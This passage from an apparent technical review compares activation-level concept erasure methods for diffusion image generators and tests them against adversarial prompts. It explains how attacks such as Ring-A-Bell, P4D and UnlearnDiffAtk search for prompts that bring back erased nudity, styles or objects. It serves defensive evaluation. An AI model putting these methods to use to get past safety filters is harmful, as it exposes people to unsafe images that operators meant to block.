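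ItD assumes that the concept has its own features and that they become clearly active whenever a prompt expresses it. Tian and colleagues note that "nudity" and "person" both involve the human body. Leaving the shared features intact protects pictures of people, but can let through prompts that express nudity mainly through those features. Detection is another weak point. Tian and colleagues set the threshold to catch every target in their accuracy tests, but those tests used ordinary prompts such as "A portrait of" followed by a name. A prompt that activates the selected features only weakly could stay below the threshold, and ItD would then leave the whole activation unchanged. When ItD does detect the concept, it discards the reconstruction error too, whereas SAeUron, as Cywiński and Deja describe it, adds the error back.

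### ActErase: overwriting with harmless values

ActErase works in the denoiser's feed-forward layers, small two-layer networks that process each position separately. GPT-4 writes ten captions containing the concept and rewrites each one as a harmless caption. The denoiser runs on both versions, and ActErase scores the importance of each activation entry from its size and the layer's weights. It then builds a mask M of ones and zeros and computes

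x_p = M ⊙ x_avg + (1 − M) ⊙ x_t,

where x_t is the activation under the current prompt, x_avg is the average activation under the harmless captions over all denoising steps, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Entries with a 1 in the mask receive the harmless average and the others stay as they were. The mask is fixed in advance, and the replacement happens at every step for every prompt.

The rule for the mask is hard to interpret. As printed, it selects entries whose importance under the harmless caption is at least τ but lower than under the concept caption. This would exclude entries that are active only for the concept, which should be the most useful to replace. *ActErase* also states that a larger τ replaces more entries, but under the printed formula it would replace fewer. τ may instead be the share of entries to select.

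The mask affects image quality. With τ = 0.01, the FID on COCO captions was 16.7, slightly better than the undefended model's 17.0. It rose to 36.7 at τ = 0.02 and 55.1 at τ = 0.03, and replacing everything raised it to 84.6. The larger settings erased nudity more thoroughly but also damaged ordinary pictures.

The replacement values don't depend on the prompt, so a stronger prompt for the concept doesn't change the masked entries. But the method relies on the concept always using the same entries, and an unusual depiction that uses entries outside the mask would get through. Results for everyday objects varied considerably. After erasure, a classifier still recognized chain saws 22% as often as before, compared with less than 1% for garbage trucks. The method doesn't check whether the concept is present, so it can also damage other content. Erasing cassette players left nine other objects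 recognizable only 39% as often as before, and erasing several unsafe concepts at once almost stopped the model from drawing people.

### Text encoder, cross-attention or feed-forward layers

These papers differ on the best place to intervene. Tian and colleagues prefer the text encoder because the prompt largely determines what a picture shows, and because small changes inside the denoiser can have unexpected effects over 50 steps. A text encoder edit runs once per picture, and theirs takes 0.22% of the generation time on Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, such an edit cannot remove anything that enters through the starting noise.

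Gaintseva and colleagues give a mathematical argument for steering cross-attention rather than the text encoder's output. For small changes, an operator can directly reproduce the effect that any edit to the text encoder's output has on the cross-attention outputs. There are usually also changes to the cross-attention outputs that no edit to the text encoder's output could produce, such as weakening a concept in one corner of the picture. The best possible edit to cross-attention is therefore at least as good as the best possible edit to the text encoder's output. The argument doesn't show that a vector computed from 50 prompt pairs comes close to the best possible edit.

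The experiments conflict more directly on whether to edit cross-attention or other layers. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered parts of the denoiser outside cross-attention, the images no longer resembled the model's normal output. ActErase, by contrast, left 6 detections of exposed body parts on I2P when it replaced feed-forward activations and 206 when it replaced cross-attention activations. Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted a direction everywhere, while ActErase overwrote a small set of entries, so each result may depend more on the type of edit than on the layer. Concepts also seem to be spread over many layers. Steering any single cross-attention layer of SDXL had a negligible effect in example images. Steering only the last 36 was enough to remove Van Gogh's style, but it removed Snoopy much less completely than steering all of them.

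### Moving to other generators

Activation-level methods carry over to a new generator if it has the component they edit. Kim and Ghadiyaram make the broadest case for this, arguing that an autoencoder trained for one text encoder should work with any generator that uses that encoder. Image generators differ widely in their denoisers, but most use one of a handful of text encoders, and the edit can be made without knowing anything about the denoiser. However, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained a new autoencoder for each generator and did not measure how well an autoencoder trained for one works in another. In SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL with two text encoders, they steered layer 11 of 12 in one and layer 29 of 32 in the other. In FLUX, they steered layer 23 of 24 in T5-XXL, a large language encoder.

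CASteer needs cross-attention layers, which SDXL and SANA have. Gaintseva and colleagues say they haven't tested it on generators without these layers, such as FLUX. The steering vectors also transfer between related models. Vectors from a single step of SDXL-Turbo worked on the full SDXL, and vectors from Stable Diffusion 1.4, used with clipping, cut detections on version 1.5 from 485 to 9.

ActErase can be used in a wider range of denoisers because nearly all transformers have feed-forward layers. Its test on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a transformer in place of the U-Net, is the best measured evidence here that an activation edit can still work after a major change of architecture. The nudity rate fell from 7.14% to 0.34%, with almost no change in how well images matched their prompts. On SDXL, the rate fell from 7.04% to 0.43%, but CLIPScore, which measures how well images match their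 prompts, dropped noticeably from 31.7 to 29.8.

| Method | Generators with measured erasure | Generators with example images only |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Steerers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL-Turbo, FLUX |
| ItD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| CASteer | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL, SANA | None |
| ActErase | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3, SDXL | None |

Concept Steerers includes a few FLUX pictures in which nudity disappears as λ becomes more negative. They show that the edit can work on that model, but not how often. Its SDXL-Turbo pictures show changes of weather, color and framing, which are easier than reliably removing a concept. None of the four papers tests an autoregressive generator, which produces a picture as a sequence of tokens. Editing the text encoder should be possible if the generator has a separate one, but if a single network handles both text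 and image tokens, an operator would first have to decide which activations count as the prompt.

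## Tests on fixed adversarial prompts

Most of the nudity results so far come from I2P, whose prompts came from ordinary users. An easy way to make the test harder is to reuse prompts that an attack algorithm produced earlier, without changing them for the model under test. Papers on activation-level erasure repeatedly use the same four collections. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion build their prompts without access to the defended model. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk compute gradients through an erased model, but researchers also reuse the prompt lists released with them as fixed sets.

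### How Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion build their prompts

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, start from the suspicion that erasure mostly breaks the link between a concept and its obvious words, so that less direct wordings still work. To find such wordings, they first compute a direction for the concept from N pairs of prompts:

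ĉ = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(Pᵢ with the concept) − f(Pᵢ without it)].

Here f is a text encoder, such as CLIP's. One pair for violence contrasts "bleeding" with "fine". The result is a difference of averages, like many steering vectors, but the attack adds it where a defense would subtract it. Given a starting prompt P, the attack aims for the encoding

f(P) + η · ĉ,

where η sets how strongly the concept should appear. This target is only a vector, and no prompt may match it exactly. The attack therefore looks for the sequence of K tokens whose encoding is closest to the target. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so Hsu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones.

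In the two-number example from the previous section, suppose a harmless prompt has the encoding (1, 3), the concept direction is (2, 0) and η is 3. The target is then (7, 3), the "strong mention" that a constant shift of 4 only partly removed. Ring-A-Bell is therefore a fairly direct test of constant-shift methods such as Concept Steerers, although in practice its search finds only an approximate match for the target.

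The nudity set starts from 95 I2P prompts and has three versions, with 77, 38 and 16 tokens per prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 accepts at most 77 tokens.

MMA-Diffusion also searches for text with a chosen encoding. According to *ActErase*, it uses gradients to move a prompt's embedding away from the original prompt and toward a target prompt, with a second loss term that involves an image. This account may be unreliable, because the appendix it comes from also describes Ring-A-Bell as a series of inference and reconstruction attacks on a model's parameters, which doesn't match Hsu and colleagues' method. Kim and Ghadiyaram classify MMA-Diffusion as a black-box attack, meaning it doesn't need access to the target model's internals. The released MMA-Diffusion set contains 1,000 prompts.

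Anyone can replay the finished prompts on any generator, because they are plain text. They have a good chance of working on a model they were not made for if its text encoder is similar. Hsu and colleagues needed only the encoder to prepare their prompts offline. They report that the prompts raised the success rate by more than 30% against most of the erasure methods they tested. They also tried some of the prompts on commercial services such as Midjourney and DALL·E 2.

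Robustness also depends on which component a method edits. If it edits only the denoiser, the attack prompt's encoding arrives there as the attacker planned. Concept Steerers and ItD edit the text encoder, so they change the encoding before the denoiser receives it.

### Concept Steerers on four prompt sets

Kim and Ghadiyaram tested Concept Steerers on all four sets with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted an attack as successful if NudeNet detected nudity with a confidence of at least 0.45. The table gives the ASR for their method and for several others, whose results they either measured themselves or took from earlier work.

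| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Set labeled UnlearnDiffAtk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 88.10% | 95.70% | 98.70% | 69.70% | 87.05% |
| Concept Steerers | 7.02% | 6.00% | 1.99% | 2.11% | 4.28% |
| TraSCE | 1.75% | 16.60% | 3.97% | 0.70% | 5.75% |
| SDID | 93.68% | 34.20% | 69.54% | 30.99% | 57.10% |
| MACE | 0.70% | 0.50% | 2.72% | 2.82% | 1.68% |

The undefended model's four scores average 88.05%, so the printed 87.05% is probably a typo. The averages give each set equal weight, although the sets differ greatly in size. Concept Steerers' percentages correspond to 20 of 285 images on Ring-A-Bell, 60 of 1,000 on MMA-Diffusion, 3 of 151 on P4D and 3 of 142 on the last set. Its lead over TraSCE, which changes the guidance at each denoising step, comes mostly from MMA-Diffusion. TraSCE did better on Ring-A-Bell and the last set.

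Shorter Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded more often against Concept Steerers. The attack success rate was 3.16% with 77 tokens, 8.42% with 38 and 9.47% with 16. The rate also rose for ESD, which edits weights, from 20.00% to 29.47% and 35.79% at the same lengths, so the cause is probably not specific to steering.

SDID is an older method that steers along a learned direction in the U-Net's bottleneck, its most compressed layer. It lowered the nudity rate on I2P from 17.8% to 3.77%, but on Ring-A-Bell its ASR was slightly higher than the undefended model's. SDID and Concept Steerers both add a fixed direction to activations, so the large gap between their results must come from where they add it, how they find it or how strongly they apply it.

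MACE, which edits the cross-attention weights and adds small trained modules, resisted the prompts better on average than Concept Steerers. In Kim and Ghadiyaram's results, Concept Steerers was the most robust only among methods that leave the weights unchanged, although they describe it as the most robust overall. MACE's images matched harmless COCO captions less closely, with a CLIPScore of 28.7 compared with 30.8 for Concept Steerers and 31.3 for the undefended model.

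Some of the test conditions favored Concept Steerers. Kim and Ghadiyaram steered more strongly on the attack sets than on I2P, and they don't state which value of λ they used to measure picture quality on COCO. The results therefore don't show that one setting gives both the 4.28% average and the reported quality. The autoencoder was also trained on I2P, the source of Ring-A-Bell's starting prompts, so its training data and Ring-A-Bell's prompts are not fully independent. Kim and Ghadiyaram stress that it never saw the adversarial sets themselves during training.

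The low scores are also specific to nudity. On 750 Ring-A-Bell prompts for violence, Concept Steerers had an ASR of 43.73%, measured with Q16, a detector of inappropriate images. The concept prompt was "violence, blood", and a single shift built from those two words may cover only a few of the visual forms violence can take. Steering at layer 8 of the text encoder instead of layer 10 raised the ASR to 83.86%.

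The set labeled UnlearnDiffAtk may not be adversarial. Kim and Ghadiyaram describe it as 142 prompts from white-box attacks, but the file they link to is a list of nudity prompts in the attack's code. ESD had an ASR of 15.49% on this set, much closer to the 20.42% that Zhang, Jia and colleagues found before optimizing the prompts than to the 76.05% they found afterward. Their test set was apparently the same size, since those two figures correspond to 29 and 108 of 142 prompts. The file therefore probably contains the attack's starting prompts, and the 2.11% for Concept Steerers is better read as another result on risky but ordinary requests.

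### ActErase and Interpret-then-Deactivate

*ActErase* reports even lower ASRs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it calculates ASR differently, dividing the number of images with exposed body parts after erasure by the number before erasure. If the undefended model produces 80 such images and the defended model produces 8, the ASR is 10%, regardless of how many prompts the set contains. The paper uses NudeNet to check the images but gives no detection threshold.

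By this measure, the ASR was 0% on MMA-Diffusion and on the set labeled UnlearnDiffAtk. On Ring-A-Bell it was 0% with 16 tokens, 1.15% with 38 and 1.08% with 77. The paper's overall average of 0.60% also includes the 1.90% ASR on ordinary I2P prompts.

ActErase's P4D score of 0.06% looks wrong. If the test used the same 151 prompts as Kim and Ghadiyaram, with one image each, a single failure would give a score of at least 0.66%. The figure may be a fraction printed as a percentage, which would make it about 6%. ActErase's overall average would then be about 1.4%, worse than two weight-editing methods in the same comparison, STEREO (1.27%) and TRCE (1.25%).

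Dividing Kim and Ghadiyaram's results by the undefended model's lets us compare the two steering papers. Concept Steerers then scores 8.0% on Ring-A-Bell and 6.3% on MMA-Diffusion, still well above ActErase. On I2P the two methods are nearly equal, at 2.0% for Concept Steerers and 1.90% for ActErase. But even this comparison is unreliable, because the two papers' results differ widely for methods they both tested. On MMA-Diffusion, ESD scores 13% in Kim and Ghadiyaram's paper after the same conversion, but 53.73% in *ActErase*. Differences in the detector threshold, the base model or the version of ESD could contribute.

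The comparisons within *ActErase* are more useful. ConceptPrune removes neurons associated with the concept from the same feed-forward layers that ActErase edits. It scored between 14% and 22% on the three Ring-A-Bell versions, so replacing activations with harmless values may resist these prompts better than removing neurons, although the two methods also choose their targets differently. AdaVD, which edits activations in the cross-attention layers, scored about 99% on every attack set and 98.41% on plain I2P prompts. It evidently failed to erase nudity at all in this setup, so we can learn little from these scores about how well it resists attacks. It also badly damaged ordinary pictures, with an FID of 163.

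Tian and colleagues tested ItD's robustness only with UnlearnDiffAtk, which gave an ASR of 12.61%, and not with Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion or P4D. The 76.05% they list for ESD is its score after optimization, so the ItD result belongs with tests of optimized prompts. They used a NudeNet threshold of 0.6 to count exposed body parts on I2P, but don't say whether they used the same threshold in the attack test. A threshold of 0.6 counts fewer uncertain detections than Kim and Ghadiyaram's 0.45.

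### FLUX and other newer generators

Two papers on FLUX test several erasure methods on these prompt sets. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) fine-tunes the model with rewards for leaving the concept out. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several models, each with one concept erased, into one. Both methods edit weights, as do two of their baselines, ESD and EraseAnything.

The baseline closest to activation-level erasure is Differential Vector Erasure (DVE), which leaves the weights alone. FLUX is a flow-matching model, so at each step it predicts a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move, instead of an estimate of the noise. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, compute this velocity for the user's prompt, for the concept to erase and for a harmless anchor concept. Let u be the direction from the erased concept's velocity to the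 anchor's, scaled to length 1, and let s = ⟨v, u⟩ measure how far the user's velocity v points toward the anchor. DVE then changes v to

v + γ(τ − s)u  if s < τ,

and otherwise leaves it alone. With their settings of γ = 3 and τ = −15, a score of −20 leads to a correction of 15 and a new score of −5. A score of −40, which indicates a stronger presence of the concept, leads to a correction of 75 and a new score of 35. The size of the edit therefore grows with the amount of the concept, as in CASteer. But DVE edits the denoiser's final output and never touches its internal activations, so it isn't an activation-level method in the strict sense.

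The next table gives each method's ASR for nudity on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX. The Ring-A-Bell column shows the range over the three prompt lengths. The averages are those printed in the papers. Four of them are calculated with each prompt length as a separate score and with I2P included. EraseAnything's seven scores average 35.12% by this method, so its printed average of 30.84% is probably an error.

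| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Set labeled UnlearnDiff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 69.60% | 41–61% | 30.49% | 37.43% | 71.31% | 50.80% |
| EraseAnything | 59.80% | 7–26% | 24.72% | 20.47% | 87.14% | 30.84% |
| DVE | 33.39% | 25–29% | 37.01% | 11.69% | 32.79% | 27.97% |
| FlowErase-RL | 8.80% | 9–15% | 2.51% | 9.65% | 4.91% | 8.73% |
| FlowErase-OPD | 10.96% | 5–12% | 0.88% | 4.39% | 2.46% | 6.08% |

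The ASR here is again measured relative to the undefended model, but it appears to count detected body parts instead of images. For example, DVE's 33.39% on I2P equals 201 detections divided by 602. Scores from these papers are therefore not directly comparable with those for Concept Steerers or ActErase. DVE may also have been at a disadvantage, because Zhang, Zhong and colleagues developed it on another version of FLUX with 28 steps, while the comparison used 12 steps.

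The stored prompts may be less effective on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion. On FLUX, five of the six attack sets (counting each Ring-A-Bell length as one) gave a lower ASR than ordinary I2P prompts for ESD, EraseAnything and DVE. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, *ActErase* reports the reverse for ESD, with a higher ASR on five of the six sets. One possible explanation is that FLUX uses a T5 text encoder alongside CLIP, and token sequences selected to produce a certain CLIP encoding may not produce an equivalent one in T5. Another is that the body-part count includes armpits and bellies, which make up 369 of the undefended model's 602 detections on I2P and can remain after a method removes explicit nudity. Neither FlowErase paper reports how often the attack prompts worked on undefended FLUX, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

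Neither paper tests a sparse autoencoder or a method that steers internal activations. *FlowErase-RL* states that existing erasure methods fail on FLUX, and Sun and colleagues write that these methods struggle on it. Both papers cite SAeUron as an example but don't test it. Both also describe ActErase but leave it out of their comparisons.

Neither the papers that introduced the steering methods nor Tian and colleagues' paper reports an attack on an activation-level method in a flow-matching model or an autoregressive generator. Kim and Ghadiyaram's example images for FLUX use I2P prompts, and *ActErase* runs the attack sets only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, not on Stable Diffusion 3, which is also a flow-matching model. It is therefore unknown how well Concept Steerers, ActErase and ItD resist attack on such models.

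### What a low score shows

A low ASR on a fixed set shows that the defense stops prompts made for another model. This protection is useful because pasting in someone else's prompt takes no skill or computing power. The tests can also expose weaknesses that ordinary prompts miss, as they did for SDID. A high ASR shows that the defense has failed, but a low one is weaker evidence that it works, because the prompts may simply be a poor match for the model.

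P4D shows how easily such a mismatch can arise. According to Kim and Ghadiyaram, its 151 prompts came from attacks on ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers the guidance away from unsafe content. In their tests, 9.27% of the prompts worked on their copy of ESD, while 98.70% worked on the undefended model. Part of the set targeted Safe Latent Diffusion, and their copy of ESD may have differed from the one originally attacked, which could explain the low rate on ESD.

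The ASR also describes a single attempt, while a real user can keep trying. Concept Steerers has a 6% ASR on MMA-Diffusion, so someone who tried 20 different prompts chosen at random from the set would have about a 71% chance of at least one success. Kim and Ghadiyaram used the seeds supplied with I2P and Ring-A-Bell, so their results on these sets don't cover retrying a failed prompt with new starting noise. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests, new starting noise was enough to revive erased concepts.

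Most importantly, tests on a fixed set don't measure how well a defense resists an attacker who searches for prompts that get past it. MACE let through 2.82% of the prompts in the set labeled UnlearnDiffAtk, but Tian and colleagues list an attack success rate of 66.90% against MACE under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack.

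## Prompts optimized against the defended model

An attacker can gain a great deal by tuning prompts against the model under test, as MACE's results show. Most published results of this kind come from two attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D.

### What the two attacks optimize

UnlearnDiffAtk starts from a target picture that shows the erased concept, which the attacker can generate with an undefended model or take from the web. The attack adds random noise ε to the picture's latent, which gives a noisy latent x_t for denoising step t. The defended denoiser then estimates the noise under a candidate prompt c′, and the attack searches for the prompt with the smallest average error:

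minimize over c′:  L(c′) = E ‖ε − ε*(x_t, c′)‖².

Here ε* is the defended model's noise estimate and E is an average over denoising steps and noise samples.

A denoiser usually estimates noise better when the prompt describes the picture. In an invented two-number example, the true noise is (1.0, −0.5) and the estimate under the original prompt is (0.6, −0.1), so the squared error is 0.32. If a new prefix changes the estimate to (0.9, −0.4), the error falls to 0.02. The prefix has given the defended model information about the picture that the erasure failed to block.

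Zhang and colleagues derive this objective by treating the image generator as a classifier. The probability that the picture belongs to a prompt c′, rather than to one of several alternatives cⱼ, is highest when

Σⱼ exp(L(c′) − L(cⱼ))

is lowest. Computing this sum would require running the denoiser for every alternative, and it is unclear which alternatives to include. But the exponential function is convex, so each term is at most

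½ exp(2L(c′)) + ½ exp(−2L(cⱼ)).

Only the first half depends on c′, so the attacker can lower this upper limit by minimizing L(c′) alone. If there is only one alternative, minimizing L(c′) also minimizes the original sum.

P4D compares two models instead. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, minimize

‖ε(z_t, c) − ε*(z_t, c′)‖²,

where c is a prompt that makes the undefended model draw the concept, ε is that model's noise estimate and z_t is a noisy latent. The attack thus looks for a prompt that makes the defended model behave as the undefended one does under c. When the defense edits weights, the attacker has to run two different networks. With activation-level erasure, one set of weights can supply both estimates, with the intervention switched off for the first and on for the second.

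Both attacks adjust continuous vectors and replace each one with the nearest entry in the token table before running the denoiser.

UnlearnDiffAtk searches for 40 iterations, while Chin and colleagues run P4D for 3,000. UnlearnDiffAtk places five new tokens in front of a prompt for nudity or another broad concept, and three for a style or object. Its search took about 26 minutes per prompt on one graphics card for the I2P prompts. One version of P4D writes a 16-token prompt from scratch, and the other inserts a new token after every three tokens of the original. Chin and colleagues generate three images from each finished prompt and count a success if any of them is unsafe.

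### Repeated tries and better searches

An attack with 40 iterations also gives the attacker up to 40 chances to get lucky. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps by attacking ESD with random text, using the same budget of 40 tries. Of their 142 nudity prompts, 29 already worked on ESD without an attack. Their percentages correspond to these results for the other 113:

| Attack on ESD | Blocked prompts that got through | Total ASR |
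|---|---|---|
| Random text | 53 of 113 | 57.75% |
| P4D | 70 of 113 | 69.71% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 79 of 113 | 76.05% |

Random text therefore achieved about two thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's gain without gradients. Zhang and colleagues also tried random seeds and reported an ASR of 14.01%, but this is the average success rate per try, so it doesn't show how many prompts would work at least once in 40 tries.

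The prefix's length and position made less difference. Across seven prefix lengths, UnlearnDiffAtk's ASR stayed between 71% and 76%. Placing the five tokens after the prompt instead of before it lowered the ASR to 66.90%. The attack also worked with target pictures from a different generator, reaching an ASR of 73.94% against an ESD model built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 when the pictures came from version 2.1.

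Chin and colleagues' results suggest that a single run underestimates how often an attacker can succeed by trying several versions of an attack. They tested P4D on 361 nudity prompts that ESD blocked but the undefended model did not. The 16-token version succeeded on 50.65% of them and the insertion version on 47.19%, but at least one of the two succeeded on 66.58%. Combining runs with 8, 16 and 32 tokens gave a success rate of 77.91%, compared with 59.00% for the best single length.

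They also tested whether prompts found against one defense work on another. Of the 16-token prompts that broke ESD, 94.90% also broke the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, but only 17.78% of the prompts found against that setting broke ESD. This may help explain why the stored P4D prompts, some of which came from attacks on Safe Latent Diffusion, worked so rarely on ESD in Kim and Ghadiyaram's tests.

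Some prompts also worked on commercial services. Chin and colleagues tested prompts that had broken all four defended models in their study, and 30.70% succeeded on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3.

Chin and colleagues also ran P4D with Safe Latent Diffusion switched off, then tested the finished prompts with it on. Against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the 16-token version of P4D succeeded 40.98% of the time, up from 25.67% when the search ran with the defense on. The success rate also rose in the other five comparisons, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. Searching with the defense on is therefore not always the strongest attack, perhaps because the defense hides useful gradients. An attacker who can switch off feature ablation could use the same method against it.

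### Nudity

Cywiński and Deja attacked SAeUron with UnlearnDiffAtk's usual settings of five tokens and 40 iterations. They compared the result with those in the attack's official benchmark. The table shows a selection of these results, all for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | ASR before optimization | ASR after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 26.06% | 85.59% |
| UCE | 21.83% | 79.58% |
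| ESD | 20.42% | 76.05% |
| MACE | 9.10% | 74.57% |
| AdvUn | 7.75% | 21.13% |
| SalUn | 1.41% | 11.27% |
| EraseDiff | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| SAeUron | 0.00% | 1.40% |

SAeUron has the lowest ASR after the attack, at 1.40%, but the rate for EraseDiff, a fine-tuning method, is only slightly higher at 2.11%. Cywiński and Deja report using 143 prompts, so SAeUron's rate corresponds to two successful attacks. EraseDiff's rate matches three successes out of 142 prompts, the size of Zhang and colleagues' set. With only two successes, SAeUron's true rate under this attack could plausibly be as high as 5%.

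The result is still the best evidence so far that activation-level erasure can withstand optimized prompts. The same attack broke ESD on about three quarters of the prompts, and even random text broke it on more than half, so SAeUron's score is unlikely to reflect only a failed search for prompts, unless the intervention interferes with the gradients. The score doesn't show whether the pictures were intact, because NudeNet detects no nudity in a badly damaged picture or an ordinary clothed portrait.

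SAFREE, a training-free guard that also works at generation time, had the highest ASR in the table after optimization, so leaving the weights unchanged is not enough to produce this robustness. ItD's ASR of 12.61% is much lower than ESD's but well above SAeUron's 1.40%. That gap doesn't show that editing the denoiser is inherently safer, because ItD and SAeUron differ in more than where they act.

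### Styles

For styles, Cywiński and Deja describe SAeUron's loss of unlearning accuracy under attack as minimal, but they plot the result without giving numbers in the text. Competing methods in the same plot lost much more accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' own style tests show that weight editing can do badly at keeping a style erased. They attacked models with Van Gogh's style erased, using 50 prompts and a classifier with 129 styles. For ESD, the attack raised the share of images classified as Van Gogh from 2% to 32%, and the share with Van Gogh among the classifier's top three styles from 16% to 76%. These figures can't be compared directly with SAeUron's, which come from a different set of styles and a different classifier.

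The denoiser depends heavily on one block for style, so a prompt probably has few other ways to bring a style back, which is consistent with SAeUron's robustness on styles. Objects depend less on a single block, so an attacker can bring one back using parts of the denoiser that SAeUron doesn't edit.

### Objects: a returned dog or a wrong label?

Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that SAeUron's unlearning accuracy drops significantly when they attack it on objects. Cassano and colleagues measured the drop in their SAEmnesia paper and added results for patch replacement in a later paper. All four tests use the UnlearnCanvas objects, with five tokens and 40 iterations.

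| Method | UA before attack | UA after attack | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% | 49.5 |
| SAeUron's features with patch replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% | 56.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% | 40.1 |
| SAEmnesia's features with patch replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% | 34.9 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the attack made the model generate the erased object despite SAeUron in about two thirds of cases. SAEmnesia resisted the attack better, which its designers attribute to the stronger link between each concept and its assigned feature. This explanation is plausible but untested, and SAEmnesia's higher UA before the attack could also account for the difference.

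Cassano and colleagues emphasize that patch replacement gave the smallest drop when combined with SAEmnesia. But the combination started 6.5 points lower than SAEmnesia alone and finished 1.3 points lower, so it was not more robust in absolute terms. Marking a wider margin around each detection didn't help either. Final UA was 54.6% for SAEmnesia's features and 28.8% for SAeUron's.

Patch replacement discards the reconstruction error wherever it detects the object, so it should have stopped most optimized prompts if they mainly worked by hiding the object in that error. It didn't, so the attack must avoid detection, use parts of the denoiser outside the edited block, or succeed only according to the classifier.

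Cywiński and Deja favor the last explanation. The UnlearnCanvas classifier assigns an object label to every image and has no "none" label. SAeUron often removes an object without replacing it, so the label becomes largely random. The attack checks the label at every iteration and counts a success when it matches the erased object, even if the image doesn't show that object.

A simple calculation supports this reply. With 20 objects and purely random labels, the classifier would name the erased object in 1 of 20 images. Over 40 independent tries, the chance of at least one such accident is

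1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

That would leave a UA of only 13%, lower than any result in the table. An accident rate of 2.6% per try would be enough to produce SAeUron's 34.2%. The real tries are not independent, because each prompt is a small change from the one before. The labels are also unevenly spread, as the many "Sea" and "Trees" labels for ESD showed, so accidental successes should be common for some objects and rare for others. Results for each object would help test the explanation.

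Cywiński and Deja's other evidence is weaker. They measured the CLIPScore between each image and the name of its erased object, and the average rose only from 0.2329 before the attack to 0.2403 after a successful one. They conclude that the attack rarely brings the object back. But they give no score for undefended pictures of the same objects, so it's hard to judge whether a rise of 0.0074 is small. An average can also hide a minority of real successes. If a fully restored object raised the score by 0.07, restoring it in about one in ten successful attacks and changing nothing in the rest would produce the same average. The object is absent from all the before-and-after images they show, but these cover only four objects, which is too few to establish how often this happens.

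Cassano and colleagues had a language model write seven prompt pairs for each UnlearnCanvas object and ran Ring-A-Bell on them, without using the defended model in the search. SAeUron's UA fell only from 82.0% to 79.5%, and SAEmnesia's from 97.5% to 97.0%. So strange prompts and a classifier without a "none" option are not enough to cause a large drop. The much larger drop under UnlearnDiffAtk must come from the repeated checks, from optimization against the defense, or from both.

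The attack can restore objects in other erased models. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ESD with a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The ASR rose from 14% to 60% for churches, from 4% to 54% for parachutes, from 2% to 36% for tench (a fish) and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks. Accidental labels can't explain increases this large, because random labels would produce a success in 40 tries only about 4% of the time. ESD edits weights, though, so the result doesn't show how often the attack restores objects erased with SAeUron.

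The reply is therefore probably right that some of SAeUron's recorded failures are wrong labels, but it doesn't show that nearly all of them are. Two additions to the test would largely settle the question. SAeUron could be given 40 random prefixes per prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did with ESD, to see how far UA falls without optimization. The images could also be checked by people or by an object detector that can report that no object is present. For now, the 34.2% is best treated as a pessimistic estimate of how often SAeUron keeps an object out of the picture under this attack.

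If the reply is right, a high UA before the attack is also weak evidence of clean erasure, because random labels would give a UA of 95% on pictures that show no recognizable object.

Kim and colleagues state that SAEParate is robust to attacks that try to restore the erased concept, but the main text of their paper doesn't name the attacks or give their success rates.

### The same erasers with fixed and optimized prompts

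A fixed set of prompts can make a defense look much stronger than it is. ESD's ASR was 15.49% in Kim and Ghadiyaram's test, which probably used the attack's starting prompts, but 76.05% when Zhang and colleagues ran the attack itself.

Both teams used NudeNet, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a threshold, so the two detectors may not have been equally strict. This can't explain most of the difference, because ESD's ASR also rose by more than 55 points in Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

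MACE shows the same pattern. Its scores vary between papers, but the gain from optimization is more than 55 percentage points for every pairing of the published figures.

Low scores on fixed prompts don't reliably show which of two methods is more robust. MACE and AdvUn, a weight-editing method trained against adversarial prompts, differ by only 1.35 points before prompt optimization but by more than 53 afterward. SalUn and EraseDiff also start close together, at 1.41% and 0.00%, but both remain fairly robust.

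For feature ablation, Cassano and colleagues' object tests give the closest comparison of the two attacks because they use the same objects for both. Some of the difference may come from accidental labels over many tries, but testing only with Ring-A-Bell would have made both SAeUron and SAEmnesia look almost immune to attack.

The low scores for Concept Steerers and ActErase come from stored prompts, so they also leave open how well these methods resist prompts optimized against them. If prompts were optimized against the steered model, Concept Steerers' attack success rate (ASR) could stay low, as EraseDiff's did, or rise above 60%, as MACE's did.

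## Learned embeddings, concept inversion and starting noise

UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D both produce prompts made of existing tokens. An attacker with more control can supply a token embedding that matches no word, or choose the starting noise instead of drawing it at random. Researchers have tested such attacks almost entirely on weight-editing methods, so we have to infer much about feature ablation and steering from how they work.

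### Learning a new word for an erased concept

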